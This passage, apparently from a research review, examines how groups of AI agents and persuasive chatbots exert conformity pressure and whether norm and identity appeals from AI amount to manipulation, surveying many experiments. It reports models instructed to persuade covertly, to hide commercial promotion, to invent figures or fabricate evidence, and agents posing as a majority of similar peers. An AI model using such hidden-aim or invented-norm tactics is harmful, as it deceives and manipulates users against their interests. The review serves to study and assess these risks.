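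Adults have conformed to robots in other versions of the task. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people resist robots on simple perceptual tasks but follow them more when the answer is uncertain, as in judging emotions. That makes sense if adults mainly use robots as a source of information, because someone who can see the lines doesn't need a robot's answer. Brandstetter's results with ambiguous lines do not fit this explanation, though perhaps people must also believe that the robots are good at the task. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought the robots could see.

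### One, three or five chatbots

Most chatbots give opinions on questions less clear-cut than the length of a line. Song and colleagues had people discuss whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The 93 participants in the analysis each talked to one, three or five agents, which they knew to be AI. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. Every group heard the same arguments, either from a single agent or divided among several, so only the number of agents differed.

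People who faced three opposing agents moved 0.51 points towards them on a 6-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five opposing agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five and three was significant. Three agents had less effect than one, so some of this pattern is probably chance.

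The pressure participants felt rose more steadily with the number of agents. Averaged over both questions, they rated the pressure to agree at about 3.0 out of 7 with one agent and 3.8 with five. In their written answers, one person reported pressure in the one-agent group, four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One wrote that the agents were "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But the number of agents had no detectable effect on informational influence, and people did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents made them.

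Song and colleagues attribute the weak result for five agents to *reactance*, the tendency to resist when persuasion feels like a threat to one's freedom. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, so five agents could also have the same effect as three, as Asch's results would suggest.

Two features of the study make the pressure harder to interpret. The people who met five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others. Within that group, each extra year of age went with about 0.035 points less pressure on the first question, so age could account for about a third of the gap on that question between people with five agents and people with one. The discussion also had a separate host agent, and participants recalled it pointing out that the others all agreed. This is an ordinary descriptive norm message that people with only one agent could not have received.

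### Agents that resemble the user

The same research group then ran a study with real money. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) showed 29 people information about the charity Save the Children and asked how much of their $5 payment they would give. Participants then discussed donating with five agents and chose an amount again. Some participants had agents that matched them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, while the rest had agents that differed from them. Social identity theory predicts that the matched agents will have more influence.

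| Agents | People | Average gift before | Average gift after | People who gave more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 13 | $0.23 | $1.04 | 8 (62%) |
| Unmatched | 16 | $0.16 | $0.38 | 4 (25%) |

People with matched agents also reported feeling more pressure from the group (4.75 against 3.11 out of 7) and saw donating as more common and more approved of. The difference between the percentages in the last column barely reaches significance by the paper's test. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The final gifts differ by $0.66, about 1.7 standard errors, and gifts in the matched group varied so much that a few generous people may have produced most of the gain.

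The experiment cannot show how much the agents raised donations, because every participant talked to agents. People might have given more the second time just because the researchers had asked again, or because the agents' arguments were good. Comparing matched with unmatched agents avoids that problem but does not show which of the four characteristics mattered. Participants had only one conversation, which lasted a few minutes of a 28-minute study, so the results don't show whether they would give more a week later.

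Feng and colleagues see groups of AI agents as a way around a limit of ordinary norm messages, which need a real majority to cite. Five agents can act as a majority for any behaviour, however rare. Whether inventing a majority is acceptable is a separate question.

### When agents disagree

An AI adviser can play the same role as the ally in Asch's experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people in Japan to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people advised by five AIs abandoned a prediction that differed from the majority's.

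| Prediction | All five AIs agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Speed dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

One dissenting AI significantly reduced how often participants switched their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. When most of the three AIs were wrong about someone's income and the participant had been right, the participant kept the correct answer 60% of the time if the AIs were split, but only 21% of the time if they were unanimous. Giving the AIs names, faces and a chatty tone did not change how much people relied on them. Three AIs improved accuracy over one on two of the three tasks, but five did not.

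Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, all three will be right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time and all three wrong 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right

34.3 ÷ (34.3 + 2.7) ≈ 93%

of the time. If the advisers are three copies of one model that always give the same answer, their agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. A user usually cannot tell which case applies.

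People seem to rely on agreement even when it doesn't indicate accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI showed people separate predictions from different kinds of input. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the predictions agreed, but people followed it more when the predictions agreed. Agents that can read one another's messages do not form their answers independently. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested conformed to other participants' answers, especially answers close to its own, and that ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

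*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested 127 people, varying how many of three agents opposed each participant over time. In one condition, all three opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. The differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. However, the study measured the size of opinion changes regardless of direction, and some people who found the agents repetitive or scripted held their original view more firmly. Some of the extra change may therefore have been away from the agents' position.

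A dissenting agent can also weaken an attempt at persuasion. In an experiment with 480 people, reported in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), one agent argued for healthier eating while another, called Yuu, listened alongside the participant. Yuu was either persuaded halfway through or stayed unconvinced. An unconvinced Yuu reduced attitude change by 0.36 points on a 5-point scale compared with having no Yuu. A persuaded Yuu did not significantly increase it. The reported differences imply that a persuaded Yuu increased attitude change by about 0.27 points if it had chatted with the participant first, and reduced it by about 0.16 if it had not. The title therefore overstates the results, since the clearest finding is that people follow an AI that stays unconvinced.

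### A convention among people and agents

All these groups had fixed opinions or scripted roles. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead let a norm develop. In groups of 24, players met in random pairs for 40 rounds, described the same abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were. Players gained by matching one another, so a shared description is a descriptive norm in Bicchieri's narrow sense, like driving on the same side of the road. The researchers varied how many players were AI agents.

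With three agents in the group, players agreed slightly more than in an all-human group, and mostly on the humans' wording. Agreement fell by 23% with eight agents and by 15% with twelve. With 18 agents it recovered, but the six people had moved towards the agents' wording. Human-led groups used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while agent-led groups listed triangles and squares.

People in the agent-dominated groups also agreed less with the description they had ended up using. When asked about individual exchanges, players generally reported being less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance disappeared in the groups with 18 agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that conformity explains the result better than persuasion. This explanation is tentative because each of these groups had only six people, but if it is right, agents can change what people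 do without winning their approval.

The forty-round experiment ran longer than most of these conversations, but it is only one experiment, and neither it nor the others measured effects after the session. Human groups can have lasting effects. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites a study in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had faced a unanimous group.

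### Why people feel pressure from software

The theory that people treat computers as social actors predicts that they will automatically feel pressure from a group of machines. Adults ignored the robots in Vollmer's study, which is evidence against this prediction, at least for tasks with a visible answer.

The kind of question seems to matter more. When predicting an income, which has a right answer, some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants said they followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct. On social questions, Song's participants did not think that five agents knew more than one, yet some felt left out. Knowing that the agents are artificial removes a reason to believe them but may not stop people from feeling like the odd one out. Participants gave their opinions in a separate survey, so their shift towards the views of three agents was not just politeness during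 the chat.

Some of the pressure may come from people. Vollmer and colleagues point out that robots usually belong to somebody and may therefore pass on pressure from their owners. A participant who knows that five agents want her to donate can guess that the researchers want it too, and the researchers will see what she gives. Asch's students likewise did not want to spoil his results. If this explains much of the pressure, the pressure should weaken when people believe that nobody will read their answers.

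## Do norm and identity appeals from AI work better than facts?

Most experiments with single chatbots and small groups of agents have had too few participants to detect a modest effect, and few have compared a norm appeal with a factual argument. Larger trials can do both, because researchers can write each persuasion strategy into a language model's instructions and assign them at random. The largest of these trials, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 participants in the UK and included a prompt about norms.

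### A norms prompt against seven others

Between December 2024 and May 2025, participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated a policy on scales from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people of a particular position without revealing that aim. They also added one of eight strategies at random, the simplest of which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

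The norms prompt combined several appeals. It instructed the model to begin by establishing shared membership of a community, then give examples of how others there might see the issue, cite statistics on local support where possible, mention endorsements from respected figures and emphasise growing momentum. The storytelling prompt instructed the model to tell an emotional story about someone it had recently spoken to online, whom it would normally have to invent.

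| Strategy | Opinion change compared with the plain prompt, in points (95% interval) | Factual claims per conversation in the last experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information: lead with new facts, figures and studies | +2.29 (+1.84 to +2.75) | 21.8 |
| Mixture: choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 (+0.92 to +1.81) | 12.4 |
| Debate: pile up reasons and rebut objections | +1.26 (+0.81 to +1.71) | 12.8 |
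| Norms | +0.04 (−0.41 to +0.49) | 12.0 |
| Plain | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 (−0.47 to +0.43) | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the user's own values | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, argue later | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | 2.4 |

The norms and storytelling prompts did no better than the plain one. The interval for norms rules out a gain over the plain prompt of more than about a fifth of the gain from information. The plain prompt still moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation, so the norms prompt must have moved them by about as much. So telling a model to use norms adds little or nothing to what it does without that instruction, which may already include some mention of what other people think.

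The test also made it hard to use norm appeals. Participants discussed 707 positions from both left and right, and the researchers chose the first ten partly because public support for them was moderate. A model arguing for a position that 45% of people hold has no majority to cite. The prompt supplied no polling figures, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training or make something up. Unlike a health campaign, which can usually promote a behaviour that most people already practise, the models could not choose which position to argue.

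Knowing more about a person might help a model choose a group that the person cares about. In half the conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments they added details such as age, education and party. This moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on average across all strategies, so the gain for norm appeals alone could be larger.

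### What the number of claims explains

The researchers used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. They conclude that AI models persuade largely by supplying a lot of information quickly. The evidence is suggestive, since the strategies also differed in other ways, and with only eight of them the correlation between claims and persuasion has a wide interval (0.77, from 0.09 to 0.99).

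The norms prompt fits this pattern badly. In the last experiment it produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain prompt, so at 0.30 points per claim it should have been ahead by

(11.95 − 4.33) × 0.30 ≈ 2.3 points.

It was 0.9 points behind, but that difference was barely significant and was one of 28 such comparisons, so it could be chance. The gap with the debate prompt is less likely to be chance. The two prompts produced almost the same number of claims, but opinions were 2.1 points more favourable after the debate prompt, a difference of more than four standard errors.

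One explanation is that a claim about how many people support a policy persuades less than a claim about what the policy would do. Another is that the norms prompt put some people off, and the extra facts only made up for it. The count includes both claims about other people and claims about the issue, so it cannot show which explanation is right. In the earlier experiments, the norms prompt produced only two or three more claims than the plain one and did 0.2 to 0.5 points better, but none of these differences was significant.

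### What the claims cost in accuracy

The researchers also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. The information prompt lowered that share, most of all for the models that produced the most claims. The table gives results for the last experiment, with the other seven strategies combined.

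| Model | Claims per conversation, other prompts → information | Accurate claims | Opinion change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

These figures imply that the newer GPT-4o made roughly two inaccurate claims per conversation with the other prompts and more than ten with the information prompt. Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, so the number of claims cannot fully explain how persuasive a model is.

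The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When researchers told Llama 3.1 in one test that it could fabricate evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive (−0.73 points, not significant). The errors look more like a by-product of requesting many facts from a model that can supply only some of them accurately.

A norm statistic is also a factual claim, and often one that a model is unlikely to have data for, especially for a small local group. The accuracy comparison is between the information prompt and all the other prompts combined, so it does not show how many of the "local" statistics given under the norms prompt were true.

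### Newer models do not always gain from facts

The advantage of facts has not held up for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the same information prompt with seven models from 2025, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage in the United States and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The study measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side after the conversation.

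Averaged across all the models, the information prompt was no better than a plain one. On immigration in the first experiment, for example, it moved 19.6% of people, compared with 21.0% for the plain prompt. But its effect varied widely between models. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. It had also lowered GPT-4.1's effect by 4.4 points (2.7 standard errors) in the first experiment, so the loss for OpenAI's models is probably real.

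To find out why, Chen and colleagues had one model read samples of conversations and propose strategies that might explain the differences, then had another model rate 4,790 conversations on the resulting ten strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link with opinion change. Each extra point on the five-point rating was associated with 0.38 points more change on the five-point opinion scale. Naming sources and giving numbers had almost no link with opinion change (0.007).

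These are correlations, and the direction of cause is uncertain. A model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the user has begun to agree, so the call to action may result from persuasion rather than cause it. This objection applies less to the rating for sources, which is consistent with the finding that the information prompt did not help on average.

None of the ten strategies was an appeal to norms or identity, but the models may still have made such appeals. The procedure looked for strategies that might explain differences between models or prompts, so it would tend to miss an appeal that appeared equally often across all of them.

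### Signing a real petition

All these results concern opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour in two petition experiments with a total of 14,779 people in the UK. Each experiment used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. One group talked with an AI model that tried to get them to sign, and a control group talked with one about a neutral subject such as fluoride or recycling.

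The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to it. They also clicked a screen slightly more often to raise funds, but this gain was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

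Facts made the AI better at changing opinions but not at getting people to sign. In the first experiment, prompts to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly generated prompts, but signing rose by about 12 points with information and 13 without. Conditions where people said they had learned more also had larger changes in opinion (a correlation of 0.87), but not larger increases in signing (−0.15).

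The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each.

| Strategy | Increase in signing, in points |
|---|---|
| Mixture of all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan (when, where and how to act) | 21.2 |
| Working up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Identity labelling, emotion, anticipated regret, evidence that individual actions matter | between 16.2 and 20.6 each, about 19 on average |
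| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The four strategies in the middle averaged 19, calculated from the overall gain of 19.7 and the figures for the other four. Facts about the issue came last, although they were among the best strategies for changing opinions. The difference between any two strategies has a standard error of about 2 points, so the mixture clearly beat facts, but the order of the rest could easily change if the study were repeated.

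This noise could also help explain why effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, since results that differ little, with much of the difference due to chance, will correlate weakly with anything. The stronger evidence for a gap between attitudes and signing is that one strategy ranked near the top on opinions but last on signing, and that the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

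### What identity labelling contributed

The identity prompt told the model to strengthen participants' view of themselves as people who act on their values, so that signing would seem natural for them. Hackenburg and colleagues base it partly on the original "be a voter" experiments, whose result larger studies failed to reproduce. A conversation can do more with an identity label than a survey question can, because the model can ask what a person cares about and then connect the label to the answer.

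If identity labelling was near the average of 19 points, it led facts by about 2.8 points, little more than one standard error. Its lead could have been at most 4.4 points. These results suggest that identity labelling did about as well as most other strategies, but not that it worked better than facts.

The second experiment also doesn't show that the label added anything, because it had no plain prompt for comparison. Every figure in the table is the effect of an entire conversation about the petition, compared with a conversation about something else. Much of the 19 points may come from raising the subject, explaining the cause and asking for a signature, which every strategy did. The *Levers* experiments included a plain prompt, and the norms prompt's effect of 8 points was no larger than the plain prompt's.

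After deciding whether to sign, participants rated how strongly they had experienced the process behind each strategy, and each strategy generally scored highest on its own process. This suggests that the models followed their instructions. The ratings are weaker evidence that these processes caused people to sign, because signing a petition gives people a new reason to think of themselves as acting on their values.

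The label is also a narrow kind of identity appeal, because "someone who acts on their values" is not a group whose members the participant could look up to or copy. The study did not test how people would respond to a model that told a nurse what nurses do, or the effect of a similar person's story, which was strong among the Rajasthan health workers.

### Taking the facts away

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how much facts contribute to persuasion by removing them. Their participants talked to AI models that argued for one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In Canada, a conversation in favour of Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.20 points. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was 2.46 points.

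Forbidding the model to use facts did not significantly reduce the effect on vote choice of conversations favouring Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney, or of conversations in Poland. Chen and colleagues add that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the missing facts may not fully explain the smaller effect of the conversations favouring Poilievre.

The turnout results come closer to showing whether people act on their views. In the United States, a model that argued for a participant's own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100, which resembles the extra signatures from people who already supported a petition. In Canada, banning facts made no difference to how likely Carney's supporters said they were to vote, but the conversations had raised that likelihood by only 0.45 points, so there was little gain to reduce.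 In Poland, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski became 4.40 points more likely to vote after a normal conversation in his favour, and the gain was 3.55 points smaller without facts. That difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), but it is a reason not to conclude that facts are useless for getting people to act.

Lin and colleagues removed facts, but none of these trials removed norms. Doing so would mean forbidding a model to mention what other people think or do, while allowing everything else. If persuasion then fell, the models must have been relying on norms without being told to. Norms may therefore account for some of the plain prompt's 8.3 points, but nobody has measured how much.

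### Motivation and behaviour two weeks later

The gap between wanting and doing also appears outside politics. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, randomly assigned 2,719 social media users to one of four interviews with an AI. In one, the AI drew out the person's own reasons for using social media less. In another, it weighed the pros and cons evenly, and in a third, it gave direct advice and information. The control interview was about how people spent their time.

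| Interview | Motivation straight afterwards, in standard deviations | Self-reported use two weeks later, in minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own reasons for change | +0.52 | 11–12 fewer |
| Pros and cons | +0.21 | 11–12 fewer |
| Direct advice | +0.43 | 24 fewer |

Direct advice was slightly less effective at motivating people but changed their behaviour the most. Chopra and colleagues attribute this to its emphasis on concrete ways of cutting down, such as app blockers, which people who received direct advice were the most likely to adopt. This fits the petition experiment, in which making a plan ranked second of eight. It also complicates the idea that information changes minds but not behaviour, because the direct-advice interview included information as well as plans.

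The use figures are self-reported, although they agreed well with the screenshots that some participants uploaded. People who had just told an interviewer they would cut down may have under-reported their use. None of the interviews used norm appeals.

### Would norms do better at getting people to act?

There is a reasonable case that norm and identity appeals from AI would work better than facts. Someone who already supports a cause may gain little from more facts about it. They may not have signed a petition because they have not got round to it or because one signature seems pointless, and learning that many others have signed could help with both. The strong results of mailings that exposed people's voting records also suggest that social pressure can get people who already accept a norm to act on it.

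There is equally good reason to doubt that norm and identity appeals work better than facts. A large number of signatures may make a supporter think their own isn't needed. Similarly, Wikipedia raised more money by stressing how few readers donate. Facebook's counter of voters had no detectable effect on turnout. In the petition experiments, identity labelling was the strategy most similar to a norm appeal, and it was not clearly more effective than the others.

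None of these five trials compared how a norm appeal and another strategy affected behaviour. The *Levers* experiments had a norms prompt but measured only opinions, and the petition experiments measured behaviour but had no norms prompt among the eight. Some of the 200 randomly generated prompts in the first petition experiment may have told the model to cite other people's support, but only about 2,100 people received any of the 200, or roughly 11 per prompt. Even if 20 of the prompts concerned norms, the estimate of their effect on signing would have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, too large to tell whether they worked better than the rest.

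The Reddit trial did test a norms chatbot on behaviour, and found nothing detectable, but only 101 people talked to that version.

A direct test would be simple to design, because a petition has a known number of signatures. The model could have the same conversation with two groups, but tell only one of them the true count and that people like them had signed. To reliably detect a difference of 3 percentage points in signing, each group would need up to about 4,400 people, more than four times as many as each strategy had in the petition experiment. If the norm added only 0.39 points, as friends' faces did on Facebook, each group would need around 260,000.

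## When is a norm appeal by a chatbot manipulation?

As a working definition, influence is manipulation when it bypasses a person's judgement, through deception or pressure, instead of informing it. A petition chatbot that makes up the number of signatures is manipulative because it gives people a false reason to sign, whereas quoting the true number gives them a fact to weigh. Some cases are harder to judge, such as when a company picks a true figure because it makes people feel left out.

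Norm appeals are easiest to justify when they correct a mistaken belief. Students who overestimate how much their peers drink may drink more than they want to and feel ashamed of it. Telling them the true figure removes the pressure created by that mistake and leaves them free to drink if they want to.

But a norm can also move people without giving them a relevant reason. In the donation experiment by Feng and colleagues, one participant wrote, "I felt pressure (to donate) because everyone else was." The others were five AI agents, so the participant had learned nothing from them about how many real people give. The pressure came from not wanting to be the odd one out, and a designer can create it whether or not the cause is good.

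### Bicchieri on when norm nudging is justified

Critics of nudging object that people who do not know what influenced them have not chosen freely, even if the result is good for them. Bicchieri replies that people rarely know what influences them anyway. They may pick an object because it is on the right, for example, and sincerely explain the choice by its quality. She thinks a nudge only makes one influence more noticeable, and that being unaware of it does not take away people's agency if the other options remain available and visible and they make the final decision.

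This reply only partly succeeds. People misremember things without anyone's help, but that doesn't excuse lying to them. Likewise, the fact that people fail to notice some influences doesn't excuse using those influences on them. Keeping the options open rules out coercion, but not deception. A health worker who reads an invented figure can still choose any option, but she bases her decision on a falsehood.

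Nudges such as automatic pension enrolment are usually defended as correcting mistakes that harm the person being nudged. This defence is weaker for norm nudges because, as Bicchieri points out, they mostly concern behaviour that affects other people, such as littering or tax evasion. Their designers can't always argue that the people nudged would later approve, so they have to show that the benefit to others justifies the influence, which is easier for a tax office than for a shop.

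Bicchieri argues that a norm nudge needs a factual justification as well as a moral one. A designer should know whether the behaviour depends on what others do, which belief about others matters, how readers will interpret the message, and whether the effect will last or backfire. Bicchieri and Dimant (2022), in *Nudging with Care*, likewise warn that norm nudges easily fail or backfire without careful design. Few of the messages in earlier studies have this factual justification, because researchers seldom asked people beforehand what they believed about the norm.

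A chatbot could correct users' mistaken beliefs about a norm by asking what they think their colleagues do and then giving the true figure. But it could also give the figure only to those who guessed too low. If the true figure is 84%, a worker who guessed 60% would be told, while one who guessed 95% would not, because her overestimate already encourages her to comply. Every statement would be true, but the chatbot would be correcting only the mistakes that make users less likely to comply.

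### Five tests

The arguments on both sides suggest five questions to ask about a norm appeal.

One test of a norm appeal is whether the figure it cites is accurate for the group and period it describes, and whether the chatbot can show where the figure came from. A model that guesses a percentage fails this test even if the guess is right.

*Is the reference group relevant?* Other health workers with the same patients and supplies are relevant to a decision about vaccines, but people of the same age in another job probably are not. A designer with enough groups to choose from can also find a flattering one. Suppose 40% of a large workforce follows a practice and the workers are divided at random into teams of ten. The chance that at least six members of a given team follow it is about 17%. Across eight teams, the chance of finding at least one such team is

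1 − 0.834⁸ ≈ 77%.

A chatbot could then truthfully report that most people in that team follow a practice that most of the workforce does not.

Whether a chatbot's norm appeal is manipulative depends partly on whether the chatbot discloses its persuasive aim. Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't disclose that aim, because an AI may be giving neutral information or trying to sell them something.

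One test of whether a norm appeal is manipulative is whether people who understood how it worked would still accept it as a reason for their choice. An appeal passes if someone could think, "They told me this because they want me to vaccinate, but most of my colleagues really do." It isn't enough that the appeal still influences people who notice it, since some people in the donation experiment felt pressure even though they knew their companions were artificial.

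*Whose interest does it serve?* The answer affects how much harm the appeal is likely to do if it fails the other tests. It does not determine whether the appeal is manipulative, since a charity can appeal honestly for other people's benefit and a doctor can lie for a patient's own good.

Some of these tests matter more than others. A deliberately false claim is deceptive even if it passes every other test, but an undisclosed aim matters little when a chatbot gives a true, relevant figure that helps the user.

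### Three appeals put to the tests

The tests can be applied to three experiments. In the Rajasthan study, the peer-statistic chatbot told health workers that 84% of the ASHAs in their block give BCG at birth. The donation experiment used artificial peers. The third experiment tested a model with a hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used a search engine and others talked to one of five AI models. In some versions the model had instructions to promote the sponsored books, and in one of these it also had instructions to conceal the promotion.

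| Test | "84% of ASHAs in your block" | Five artificial peers | Book chatbot with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | No, the researchers invented the figure | No, the agents' ages and jobs were made up | Probably for the most part, since models that promoted books without hiding it rarely made up facts |
| Relevant group? | Yes | No, programs have no money to give | Sometimes, if other readers share the user's taste |
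| Aim disclosed? | Only afterwards | People knew the agents were AI | No |
| Survives noticing? | No | Doubtful | For most people, but not all |
| Whose interest? | Research | A charity's | The seller's |

The 84% figure fails the most important test because it was invented. Telling participants this afterwards limited the harm, but a real figure would have avoided the deception. In a health chatbot used outside a study, the same claim would be a lie that nobody corrected, even if it promoted the right treatment.

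Artificial peers are harder to judge because their arguments may be sound and users may know the peers are artificial. But five agents that resemble the user look like a sample of similar people, even though one designer wrote their instructions. Feng and colleagues warn that designers could use such systems to push users into decisions against their own interests.

In the version of the book chatbot where models promoted the sponsored books without hiding it, they used social proof 33 percentage points more often for those books than for others. But this did not significantly predict which book people chose. The best predictors were adding caveats to the rival books and describing those books flatly. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. Still, they suggest that a shop could steer people with accurate descriptions and no norm appeal, and that accuracy alone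 doesn't rule out manipulation.

### What users notice

Website designers have long used *dark patterns*, such as hidden opt-outs, to push users into things they would not otherwise do. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to manipulative or deceptive strategies in conversation, whether or not the developer intended them. That suits language models, which can learn to flatter users without anyone planning it. However, the definition also refers to steering people towards beliefs or choices "they might not otherwise adopt", which any successful argument does. It therefore relies mainly on the words "manipulative or deceptive" to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and something like the five tests is needed to explain them.

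Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one neutral answer and one that contained a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot pretended to be an authority, pursued a commercial agenda or intruded on their privacy. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which resemble ordinary chatbot behaviour. A few accepted or even preferred manipulative answers because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

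These results may help explain why the health workers in Rajasthan followed wrong advice so much more often when it came from a friendly colleague than when it came from the health department. People may recognise a claim to authority as an attempt to influence them, but see friendliness as good manners. Neither study tested this explanation, and the workers' training may account for the difference instead.

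In the book experiment, people chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, 61.2% with a model that promoted sponsored books and 40.7% when the model hid its aim. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the promoting model reported any bias, and about 80% of the products they named were sponsored. When the model hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias. Concealment therefore cut the model's gain over the search engine by about half, from 39 percentage points to 18, but cut the share of people who noticed bias by only about a third. Hiding the aim would benefit a seller only if being noticed did more harm than the lost sales.

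Feeling manipulated is also an unreliable sign of manipulation. In an abstract published by The Living Library, Bicchieri and Dimant list being "perceived as manipulative or coercive" among the risks of norm nudging. But people may object to an honest appeal because it is obvious and miss a dishonest one. They may also predict their own reactions poorly. Rüger and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people expected a preselected option, but not social proof, to threaten their autonomy. In their own study, students who saw one or the other felt more guided by social proof.

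### Do labels and warnings weaken the appeal?

Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure as a remedy. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% without the label. The 5.7-point fall was not significant, but the published standard errors give an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the label could have had a modest effect. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study, so the comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment.

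People who kept choosing sponsored books were not necessarily manipulated. The researchers picked these books at random, so the books were as good as the others on average, and a reader who knew about the sponsorship could reasonably choose one.

A choice offered after the experiment comes closer to testing whether people stand by a decision once they notice what influenced it. Everyone chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then learned which books were sponsored and why, and could change their decision. Between 30% and 39% initially kept the book. After the disclosure, that share fell by about 5 points in each group whose model had promoted books, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept them, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Most people therefore stood by their choice.

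The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. They had known that the books were sponsored, but apparently not how the sponsorship had shaped the chatbot's arguments. A label doesn't show, for example, that the chatbot has described the competing books in fewer words.

Warning users about the tactic itself as it happens may work better. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied with them less after a just-in-time warning. For a norm appeal, the warning could be a note such as "This shop asked the chatbot to mention other customers' choices." None of these studies tested such a note.

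An agent seems to keep much of its influence when people are told only that it is artificial. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn told participants beforehand that their avatars of public figures were AI simulations with no link to the real people, and the avatars still changed which products people chose. The study had no comparison group without this notice, so the notice may have weakened the effect somewhat.

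### What developers and the law forbid

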